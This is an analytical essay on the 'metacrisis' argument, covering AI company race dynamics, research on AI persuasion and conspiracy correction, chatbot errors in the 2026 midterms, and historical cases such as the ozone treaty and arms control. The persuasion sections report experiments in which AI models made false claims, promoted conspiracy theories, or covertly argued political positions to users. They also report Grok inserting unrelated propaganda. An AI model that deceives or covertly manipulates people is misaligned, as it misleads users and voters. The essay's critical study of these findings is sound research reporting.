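Some evidence suggests that the leading American companies are in an assurance game. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI publicly agreed on the need to slow down. Two months earlier, employees of frontier AI companies had published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement that 1,386 of them signed. It described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support international work on ways of slowing down together. Employees don't set company strategy, but executives who ignored them would risk losing them to rivals.

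Anthropic's choices are more informative than the statements. It accepted a 14-day wait on its own and proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone. A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would have accepted no wait, while one that didn't care about rivals could have adopted the full 60 days at once. The shorter wait suggests that competition is holding Anthropic back, though the company might also want to try a short wait before a long one.

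Some participants seem to want a race. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to the competitors, opposed a slowdown. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for shared safety standards but also praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei may be sincere, but a slowdown that preserves everyone's position appeals most to whoever is ahead, and companies that are behind have more to gain from breaking it.

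An assurance game therefore best describes the leading American developers, though each will exercise a little restraint even if the others do not. This conclusion is tentative because the companies have not yet been assured that their rivals would slow down too. They have no agreed limit on the pace of development and no complete system for checking one another, and Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. Both OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November, two months after their leaders had agreed on the need to slow down. A verified limit covering every leading developer would be a clear test. If companies tried to evade it even when they knew that their rivals were complying, the prisoner's dilemma would be the better model.

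The rivalry between the United States and China looks more like a race that at least one side wants to win. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and American chip policy aims to preserve a lead. It is much less clear what Beijing would accept. Schmachtenberger's diagnosis therefore fits the competition between states better than the competition between companies, which a national government can regulate.

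## Is the shared ability to work out what is true failing, and does AI make it worse?

The Consilience Project began with public sensemaking because its founders think people can't manage any other danger until they agree on what is happening. If one government thinks a new AI model is dangerous and another thinks it is harmless, they won't agree to delay it, even if both would want the delay once they saw the danger. The Consilience Project calls an accurate understanding of the world "a necessary prerequisite" for dealing with humanity's problems. It believes this understanding is getting worse while technology makes mistakes more harmful.

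Schmachtenberger explained how this happens in a 2022 podcast interview, Neurohacker Collective's *Homegrown Humans*. Combined with the project's own statements, his account has five steps:

1. There is more information than anyone can check, so people have to decide whom to trust.
2. Social media competes for attention. It shows people what confirms their views, along with the most extreme members of the other side.
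3. Politicians, journalists and ordinary users mislead one another on purpose, because social media rewards it.
4. People lose trust in the institutions that used to settle factual questions, and each group adopts a narrative of its own.
5. Groups that believe different facts can't agree on what to do, so coordination fails.

Schmachtenberger's main example is the origin of Covid-19. Early in the pandemic, many people dismissed a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory, although scientists had not ruled it out. He thinks people who accepted the official view without question were captured by a narrative just as much as those who saw plots everywhere. This is fair, but it makes the fourth step hard to measure, because a fall in trust could mean that people are reasoning badly or that they have noticed an institution's mistakes.

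It is also unclear how much has changed. Schmachtenberger says that polarisation and distrust of institutions have been growing since around the Vietnam War, so social media may have sped up the trend but cannot have started it. Exposure to false stories is also a poor guide to belief in them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey taken after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Within a week, half of Americans had heard the claim that the shooting was staged, but only 11% believed it. To show a decline, researchers would have to ask comparable questions over many years, and the Consilience Project offers no such data.

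### Facts, trust and meaning

The movement often treats three separate problems as one: people disagree about facts, distrust the institutions that report them, or lose their sense of what is worth doing. A patient can distrust a health agency and still believe that its vaccine works, and someone who accepts everything climate scientists report can still see no point in acting on it. The Consilience Project moves straight from the difficulty of telling true from false to the difficulty of knowing "what truly matters", whereas Rowson at least lists failures of knowledge and of meaning separately.

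Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, also distinguish a loss of agreement about who is a reliable witness from confusion about what kinds of things exist, such as whether a chatbot has a mind. They suspect that long conversations with AI change how people form beliefs as well as which beliefs they hold. In their worst case, each person has a chatbot and a private standard of truth. This is a hypothesis, and they don't measure how common it is.

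The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may not fix the others. Costello and colleagues asked Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the Trump shooting to discuss it with an AI model that argued against them. Their belief in a conspiracy fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who discussed something else, but their trust in the official explanation, which hardly existed at the time, did not detectably rise. When the researchers repeated the experiment after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, belief in a conspiracy fell by a similar amount and trust rose by about 5 points.

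### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. In these, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Each then discussed the statement for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, which had instructions to change the person's mind, and rated their agreement again.

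On average, people who had the conversation moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group did. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at first. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Using personal data to tailor arguments to the individual, as many people fear AI will do, added less than half a point to AI's persuasive effect. Providing information helped more, as models instructed to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Extra training also made a small, freely available model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a developer's safeguards can't stop others from obtaining this ability.

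The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. Models persuaded people by making more claims, and they made more mistakes when they did so.

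This trade-off may be fading. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of those claims passed an accuracy test. The result covers only one model, but it suggests that a persuasive AI can also be accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, which again suggests that the advantage came from the amount of information.

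In that study, participants who heard a larger share of false claims were scarcely more likely to think their partner had lied, so they could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The AI's persuasive effect also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, though the effect might not wear off in people who talk to the same system every day.

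### AI that corrects false beliefs

Facts from an AI can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that a short conversation with AI could substantially reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they replicated the result and looked for its cause in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and an AI model answered those reasons.

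In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall of only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. A single written message worked almost as well as a conversation.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, by 9.1 when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.6 when the AI aimed only to inform. When the AI had to persuade without evidence, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Removing evidence clearly made the AI less persuasive, but the experiment could have missed moderate differences between the other versions.

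These results count against the most pessimistic version of the sensemaking argument, in which people captured by a narrative no longer respond to facts. Participants responded even when the belief was important to them or their friends shared it. But they did not usually abandon the belief. In the second experiment, about three-quarters of believers still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

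The experiments after the two shootings showed that correction also works on new stories, but its wider effects are uncertain. About a month after the Kirk experiment, participants who had talked to the debunking AI were no less likely than others to suspect a conspiracy behind a more recent attack on a church. However, they scored about 3 points lower on belief in conspiracies generally.

The same method can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and randomly chose whether an AI would argue for it or against it. Belief changed by these amounts on a 100-point scale:

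| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o with normal safeguards | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

All of these models were allowed to lie except the version told to be accurate, and truth had no consistent advantage when lying was allowed. Telling the model to be accurate removed most of the harm and little of the benefit, though GPT-4o could still mislead by choosing true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories, and it lowered belief by 14 points even when the researchers told it to raise it. Developers can therefore build models that resist this use, but most of the models tested did not resist it.

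The researchers found two more reasons for optimism. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. Participants were also more careful in public than in private. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who said they would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, that share rose by at most 9 points with any model. However, the posts were mock posts, and outside a laboratory nobody arranges for people to receive a correction immediately after a false claim.

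### Are the fears overstated?

In all of these experiments, researchers recruited the participants and arranged the conversations. Sceptics doubt that such conversations happen often enough in ordinary life to matter, and in 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues raised this doubt about their own results.

The sceptics' best evidence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026). They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

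The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the secret campaign would have changed support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to make its argument. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is also a much weaker argument than a long discussion. Even among users who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

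Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. In May 2025, for example, people noticed when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. And few people ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

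This is a strong reply to the fear that a company could shift a nation's opinions with a hidden instruction, but a weaker reply to other fears. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a developer could train a model to be persuasive. Small effects can also decide close votes. If two-fifths of voters used a biased chatbot and support among them rose by 1 point, total support would rise by 0.4 points and the gap between the two sides would change by 0.8. That would reverse only a very close result, and the 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

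### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns used AI heavily in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the spending was more than 3,000 times that of 2024 and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The multiple is so large mainly because campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on such ads in 2024.

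Some of the ads were deceptive. Republican groups used AI to show opponents beside divisive Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. But other campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage, so the $137 million total does not measure spending on deceptive ads.

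It also does not measure persuasion. Velez and colleagues note that ordinary campaign advertisements have about as small an effect on voters as their secret chatbot did. AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, but that alone is no reason to expect them to be more persuasive. A realistic fake might be more persuasive if voters believed it.

Chatbots can also misinform voters with answers that aren't meant to persuade. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes an October test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In the test, 14% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated, and about 6% could have led someone to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards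 may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, report that the guides were often wrong, and that many of the errors came from websites that also seemed to be partly AI-made. A chatbot can therefore repeat another AI system's mistakes, and a voter who checks its answer against a second chatbot may find the same mistake again.

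These errors fit the first step of Schmachtenberger's mechanism better than the third. Voters relied on a source that was sometimes wrong and that they could not easily check, but nobody was trying to mislead them. The error rates don't show how many people lost a vote as a result. They also don't show that AI left voters worse informed overall, because voters might have found similar errors in search results or heard them from friends.

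### From bad information to failed coordination

The claim that worse information leads to worse collective decisions matters most to the metacrisis argument, but it has the least evidence behind it. The Consilience Project asserts it without giving any data. Researchers have measured how well AI persuades people, and the field experiment gives a first estimate of how rarely it has the chance to do so. But the researchers measured the opinions of individuals who didn't have to reach a decision with anyone else.

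In game theory, the link seems strong in some situations and absent in others. Two AI developers in a prisoner's dilemma can know every payoff, fully agree about the danger and still rush. The heads of the leading AI companies agreed on the need to slow down but had no way to hold one another to it, and better sensemaking would not have given them one.

Shared beliefs matter much more in a stag hunt, in which each side will be careful if it expects the others to be. Suppose five governments must all sign a treaty for it to work, and each will sign only if it accepts the evidence of danger. If each is 90% likely to accept it, and their judgements are independent, there is a 59% chance that all five will sign. If confusion lowers the 90% to 80%, the chance falls to 33%. Real governments see much of the same evidence, so their judgements are not independent and the fall would probably be smaller.

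Cooperation may also need less agreement than the project assumes. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals while disagreeing about almost everything else. They needed to agree on how many weapons each side had and to have a way to check. A fine for skipping safety tests can likewise deter a developer who thinks the tests are pointless. The list of facts that most need protecting may be fairly short, including what a rival is building and whether it is keeping its promises.

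Public confusion would also have to change what governments do. Voters may repeal a carbon tax because they doubt that the climate is warming, or because they accept the science but don't want to pay. In Ostrom's experiments on shared resources, people took less from a common pool once they could talk to one another. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could adapt these experiments by giving some groups accurate information about the pool and others conflicting reports, then comparing how much each group took. If the groups with conflicting reports used up the pool even when they could talk and punish cheats, that would support the claim that coordination depends on sensemaking.

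## Does history show that attempts to solve global problems make them worse?

Even people who agree on the facts and act together can choose a remedy that does more harm than the problem. Schmachtenberger's organisations have published two documents arguing that this happens often. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) is mainly about technology. The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (January 2025) extends the argument to treaties, social movements and charity. It concludes that history offers no strategy good enough for the dangers people now face.

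### Progress and its side effects

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Lead also damages children's brains. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that children under five lost 785 million IQ points because of lead exposure in 2019 alone. The last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so only in 2021.

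The article uses this story to argue that people call a change progress when it improves whatever they are measuring, and overlook the harm it does elsewhere or later. It also argues that competition discourages companies from preventing such harm, so innovation normally causes it. The article applies this criticism to the usual evidence of progress, including longer lives, less poverty, more schooling and fewer wars. It still describes anaesthetics and the end of smallpox as valuable, and presents advanced technology as part of any good future. But by its standard, a change counts as progress only if the people responsible looked for its side effects and dealt with as many as they reasonably could.

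Its main case is artificial fertiliser. Crops need nitrogen, but they can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. In 1909 Fritz Haber found a way to turn this gas into ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had made the process work on an industrial scale. Farmers could then grow far more food on worn-out soil. The article accepts that this largely freed people from famine, and that almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without it.

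It then lists more than thirty kinds of harm. Some come directly from the fertiliser, such as nitrates in drinking water and the emissions from making and using fertiliser, which are about 2% of the world total. Others are indirect. More food led to more people, who wanted more beef, so ranchers cleared parts of the Amazon rainforest, which disturbed rainfall far beyond Brazil. The list also includes genetically modified crops, the overuse of antibiotics on farms and the loss of seasonal food.

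The article acknowledges that some of these links are stronger than others, but a list can't show whether the harm outweighs the benefit. Two-fifths of the world's population is more than three billion people. Average life expectancy worldwide has roughly doubled since 1900, from a little over 30 years to more than 70, which counts against the article's suggestion that "solving famine would simply kill us, albeit more slowly". The Consilience Project replies that many of the extra years are unhealthy and lonely. Even if that makes those years less valuable, it hardly makes famine preferable. The case supports the more modest conclusion that farmers could have produced much of the same food with less damage if governments had limited pollution from the start.

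### The case against past reforms

*Reality Check* goes further. The Civilization Research Institute argues there that even the best-funded and best-intentioned efforts have often been "net harmful". Besides the history of OpenAI and Anthropic, its examples include:

- the punishment of Germany after the First World War, which helped the Nazis to power;
- biofuels, which led farmers to plough up wild land and use more chemicals;
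- the American civil rights movement, which prompted the FBI to expand its spying on activists;
- research meant to prevent pandemics, which may have caused Covid-19 through a laboratory leak.

The institute's main explanation is that powerful groups often profit from the problem. They fight the reformers and learn how to resist the next attempt. The institute compares this to a vaccine, which trains the body's defences by exposing them to a weak attack. In one of its examples, activists won a ban on hunting harp seals in Canada. A few years later, after the activists had moved on to other causes, the hunters got the ban overturned and gained new legal protections. In another, a Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed CIA abuses in 1975 and won limits on the agency's power, but later governments removed nearly all of those limits.

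The institute accepts that some attempts have succeeded. Its clearest example is the campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch by drinking contaminated water. The campaign, which former US president Jimmy Carter championed for decades, relied on education, hygiene and simple water filters. Nobody made much money from the disease, and employers gained healthier workers. The World Bank estimated that eradication would return 29% a year on the money spent. The institute describes the disease as eradicated, which is slightly premature, since there were still 15 cases in 2024, down from about 3.5 million in 1986.

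This account helps explain why some problems are harder than others. But opposition can't be the whole explanation, because the institute also notes that landmines remain in the ground although no major power wants them there. Nor does the account show that reforms usually backfire. The FBI spied on civil rights leaders, but the movement also won laws against segregation and protections for black Americans' right to vote. Judging the movement net harmful would require weighing the surveillance against those gains.

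The examples can't show how often reform fails, because the institute chose them. It calls the range of strategies "wide and representative" in its introduction, but says in its closing note that it selected examples to illustrate its assessment and that many charts show improvement. A fairer test would start with a list drawn up before anyone looked at the results, such as every global environmental treaty signed between 1970 and 2000, and count how many had helped.

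The institute also traces the harms of attempted solutions further than their benefits. It links the United Nations to decades of war in the Middle East because the UN backed the partition of Palestine in 1947. By the same reasoning, the UN deserves credit for the end of smallpox, which its health agency declared eradicated in 1980 after a campaign that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported. Counting every distant consequence would mean including such benefits too, and the total would be very hard to calculate.

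### Compared with what?

Many of the charts in *Reality Check* show a problem growing while people tried to stop it. That doesn't prove their efforts failed, because the right comparison is with what would have happened without those efforts.

Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy, 90 of them from fossil fuels, and its government starts to subsidise solar power. Twenty years later the country uses 150 units, 110 of them from fossil fuels. Fossil fuel use has risen by 20 units, which looks like failure. But the effect of the subsidy depends on how much energy the country would have used without it. If fossil fuels had kept their 90% share, the possibilities would include these:

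| Energy use without the subsidy | Fossil fuel use without the subsidy | Effect of the subsidy on fossil fuel use |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 135 | 25 units lower |
| 130 | 117 | 7 units lower |
| 120 | 108 | 2 units higher |

In the first case, people would have wanted the same amount of energy without solar power, so solar replaced a lot of coal and gas. In the third, cheap solar power led people to use so much more energy that fossil fuel use ended up slightly higher than it would have been without it. The chart of actual fossil fuel use would look the same in all three cases.

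A rising total can still show that an effort was too small, because the climate responds to the carbon dioxide in the air, not to the emissions people avoided. The institute's charts therefore support its claim that past efforts have been inadequate much better than its claim that they did harm. The Consilience Project itself makes the right comparison, with what would have happened otherwise, when it says that without regulation, the disasters of leaded petrol, thalidomide and asbestos "would have been far worse".

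### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They break down ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The Civilization Research Institute treats the ban on them as a typical compromise with a vested interest. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, got only about 2% of its revenue from them, but it resisted a ban until it had patented substitutes. The first substitutes, HCFCs, still did some damage to the ozone layer. The next, HFCs, don't damage the ozone layer, but they do warm the climate.

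The ozone layer has nevertheless begun to recover. The United Nations' World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst that year, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. Weather affects the hole from year to year, but the chemicals that cause it are declining too. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that since about 2000 their level over Antarctica has fallen roughly a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared.

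Under current policies, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 assessment and may soon change, since the next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* page. In *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, Kovac warns that extreme weather may be slowing the recovery.

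The institute is right that HFCs created a new problem. Some of them trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, according to Wang's Xinhua report *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (2026). Governments responded in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to phase HFCs down. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified it, and the WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

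But CFCs were also greenhouse gases, and often stronger ones. The most common HFC traps about an eighth as much heat, weight for weight, as the CFC it mainly replaced. In 2021, the climate scientist Paul Young and colleagues modelled a world in which CFC use kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, this added about 2.5°C of warming by 2100, partly because extra ultraviolet light damaged plants that absorb carbon dioxide. So even if governments had done nothing about HFCs, the ban on CFCs would probably have left the climate cooler.

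The story is also relevant to Rutt's plan for a carbon tax and tariff, which Schmachtenberger thought could not work. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out CFCs, restricted CFC trade with countries that had not joined, and eventually every country did. DuPont stopped opposing a ban when it saw that one would create a market for its substitutes, and then pressed other companies to accept the phase-out. The treaty ended a multipolar trap by making it in the interest of countries and companies to cooperate.

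Fossil fuels are much harder to phase out than CFCs. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont could give them up without risking its survival. Coal, oil and gas supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some governments depend on them for most of their income. The ozone treaty is a precedent for the kind of agreement climate policy needs, though on a far smaller scale.

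### Nuclear weapons

The Civilization Research Institute says that the world's nuclear arsenal is thousands of times deadlier than at the start of the Cold War, despite decades of talks. It adds in an endnote that the number of warheads fell 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,100 in 2024.

The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting date. In 1950 the United States and the Soviet Union together had 304 weapons, with a total explosive power that the institute estimates at about 3 megatons, equal to 3 million tons of TNT. It estimates the American arsenal today at more than 580 megatons, about 190 times as much. A multiple in the thousands requires an even earlier starting date, when the United States had only a handful of bombs.

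Counting from either starting date also means blaming arms control for weapons that countries built before it began. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range missiles dates from 1972. By then the explosive power of the American arsenal had passed its peak, about 20,500 megatons in 1960, according to figures the US Department of Energy has declassified. By the institute's estimate, today's American arsenal has about 3% of that power. Its endnote also says that the total destructive power of the world's arsenals is far higher than in the Cold War, which is clearly wrong for the American arsenal.

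The institute's better point is that treaties moved the competition from the number of weapons to their quality. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides could put several warheads on each missile, and the total number of warheads kept rising until 1986. But the United States had begun doing this in 1970, so the agreement did not start that part of the race, though it left it open. Later treaties limited warheads as well, but they coincided with the end of the Cold War and were only partly responsible for the cuts that followed.

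Fewer warheads don't necessarily make war less likely. Faster missiles give leaders less time to recognise a false alarm, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons, up from two in 1950. But nine may be fewer than people had reason to expect. President John F. Kennedy worried in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, though this was not a careful forecast. Nobody can directly measure how these changes have affected the chance of war, and 12,100 warheads are still enough to cause a catastrophe. The danger may also be growing again, since New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

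The institute therefore has good reason to say that arms control has not made the world safe. But to show that arms control did more harm than good, the institute would have to explain why the two sides would have built fewer weapons or slower missiles without treaties.

### Extreme poverty

Both documents say that about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. This seems roughly true, though records from that time are unreliable. The world had about a billion people in 1800, and historians estimate that around 80% of them were extremely poor. By the World Bank's measure, about 800 million of today's more than eight billion people are extremely poor. The share has therefore fallen to around 10%, and the number of people who are not extremely poor has risen from perhaps 200 million to more than seven billion.

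Both figures matter, because 800 million people in poverty is a vast amount of suffering whatever the size of the population. But the number alone is a bad measure of whether economic and social change has helped. If a country doubled its population and halved its poverty rate, it would have the same number of poor people, even though each child born there would be half as likely to grow up poor.

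The Consilience Project also objects that the World Bank sets its poverty line far too low. With a line of $6.85 a day, it says, poverty has barely fallen in thirty years. The number of people below that line has indeed stayed near 3.5 billion, but their share of the world's population fell from about 70% in 1990 to 44% in 2024. Its other objection is that measures in dollars ignore what people grow, hunt or gather for themselves. Modern surveys do put a value on home-grown food, but they are worse at valuing access to common land, and estimates for 1800 are even less reliable. This objection therefore weakens comparisons with 1800 more than comparisons with 1990.

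Since 1990, the number of people in extreme poverty has fallen from about 2.3 billion to roughly 800 million. This contradicts the Civilization Research Institute's claim that none of the UN's Millennium Development Goals was meaningfully achieved by 2015. By the UN's count, the world met the target of halving the share of people in extreme poverty five years early, in 2010. However, much of the fall took place in China, where incomes were growing quickly before the UN set the target in 2000, so meeting the target doesn't show that setting it made a difference. Equally, a policy can help even if the problem it addresses gets worse.

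### Fossil fuels and renewable energy

Energy is the institute's strongest example. The institute says that all the world's wind, solar and other clean power and every climate agreement have made only a "negligible dent" in the growth of fossil fuel use. According to its notes, total energy use rose 2% to a record in 2023, while the fossil fuel share fell from about 81.9% to 81.5%.

Those figures imply that fossil fuel use rose about 1.5%. If fossil fuels had kept their share, it would have risen 2%, so the shift to other sources reduced the growth by about a quarter. This estimate depends on small differences between rounded numbers and assumes people would have used just as much energy without the shift. Still, a quarter in one year is more than the "rounding error" the institute describes.

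Researchers disagree about how much clean energy replaces fossil fuels. The institute cites Richard York and Shannon Bell, who argue that renewables have mostly added to the world's energy supply. It also cites a 2024 study by Selin Karlilar Pata and Mehmet Balcilar, which found that in richer countries a 1.15% increase in renewable energy displaced 1% of fossil fuel use on average. The institute doubts that this holds worldwide, because rich countries have moved some of their most polluting industries abroad.

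More recent figures are somewhat more encouraging. The energy think tank Ember found that in the first half of 2025, solar and wind generation grew by more than global electricity demand did, so fossil fuel generation fell slightly from a year earlier. But electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy consumed by end users. Most cars, ships, furnaces and boilers still burn fuel directly.

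The institute exaggerates how long a renewable power plant takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. It says this takes "years or even decades." An endnote calculates the time by dividing the plant's working life by the ratio of the energy it produces to the energy it takes to build and run. For solar panels that last 25 to 30 years and have a ratio of between 4 and 10, this gives 2.5 to 7.5 years. For wind turbines, the endnote gives a range of a few months to seven years. Both ranges are well short of decades, although counting batteries and power lines would lengthen them.

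Climate policy has so far failed to make the world's fossil fuel use fall steadily, and no earlier treaty has changed anything so central to the economy. That supports the institute's claim that there is no adequate precedent, but not the claim that climate policy has done more harm than good.

### Do all civilizations destroy themselves?

The Consilience Project writes that none of the great civilizations of the past exists today, and that all "succumbed to the dynamics of collapse". It gives war, failing institutions and environmental damage as causes, and warns that the citizens of ancient Rome probably also thought their civilization was different.

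This makes collapse sound more uniform than it was. Spanish invaders and the diseases they brought destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, which might otherwise have lasted much longer. The article itself lists conquest as a cause of collapse, so its history can't show that every civilization destroys itself.

The word "collapse" also covers very different events. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter defined it in 1988 as a rapid and substantial loss of social and political complexity, such as the breakdown of a central government and its trade networks. Most people and much of their culture can survive that. The last western Roman emperor lost his throne in 476, but the eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453, and hundreds of millions of people now speak languages descended from Latin. The Maya abandoned many of their great cities between the eighth and tenth centuries, yet millions of people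 speak Mayan languages today. Chinese dynasties fell repeatedly, but the writing system and much of the culture continued.

States seem to become more fragile with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. A state that faces a constant risk of ending will eventually end, but we can't infer from that whether its people survive.

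The Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls states and empires "Goliaths" because a few people dominate the rest by force. He argues that Goliaths arose where rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. As the elite took more, inequality weakened the society until a drought, an invasion or a civil war could bring it down. Ordinary people were sometimes better off afterwards because they no longer paid taxes to an empire. Skeletons suggest that people in western Europe grew taller after Rome fell.

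Kemp and Schmachtenberger both describe competition for power in their accounts of history, but Kemp puts more weight on domination within a society, while Schmachtenberger emphasises rivalry between groups. If Kemp is right, a major cause of collapse would remain even if the world's rulers agreed to stop competing.

Kemp nevertheless shares Schmachtenberger's fear about the future and considers self-destruction the most likely outcome. A Roman farmer could go on growing food when the empire failed, but few people today could feed themselves without distant farms, power grids and factories. Past rulers also had no nuclear weapons to use as they lost control. And when one society fell, its neighbours usually survived, whereas a collapse today could spread through the whole world economy. The relatively mild collapses of the past therefore offer only limited reassurance. They are also a weak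 basis for predicting doom, because the only global civilization so far has not collapsed. The Consilience Project itself says that "collapse is not inevitable", provided that people adopt a more mature idea of progress.

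## What would it mean to redesign civilization, and what has been tried?

The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022) describes chaotic breakdown and authoritarian control as the two likely outcomes. Schmachtenberger's "third attractor" is a civilization that avoids both, but this definition doesn't specify what people should build.

The obvious way to prevent each danger makes the other more likely, as the writer Benjamin Life explains in P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*. Surveillance that can catch someone building a biological weapon can also catch dissidents, but if it were abolished, an attacker could work undetected.

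The dilemma is real, but it is more severe for some dangers than for others. Many countries control the sale of explosives without reading everyone's letters, and a court can limit a search to one suspect. Such compromises work as long as mass killing requires rare materials or a large team. They would be much harder to keep if one person could kill many people with household goods.

### Policing, world government and a Gardener

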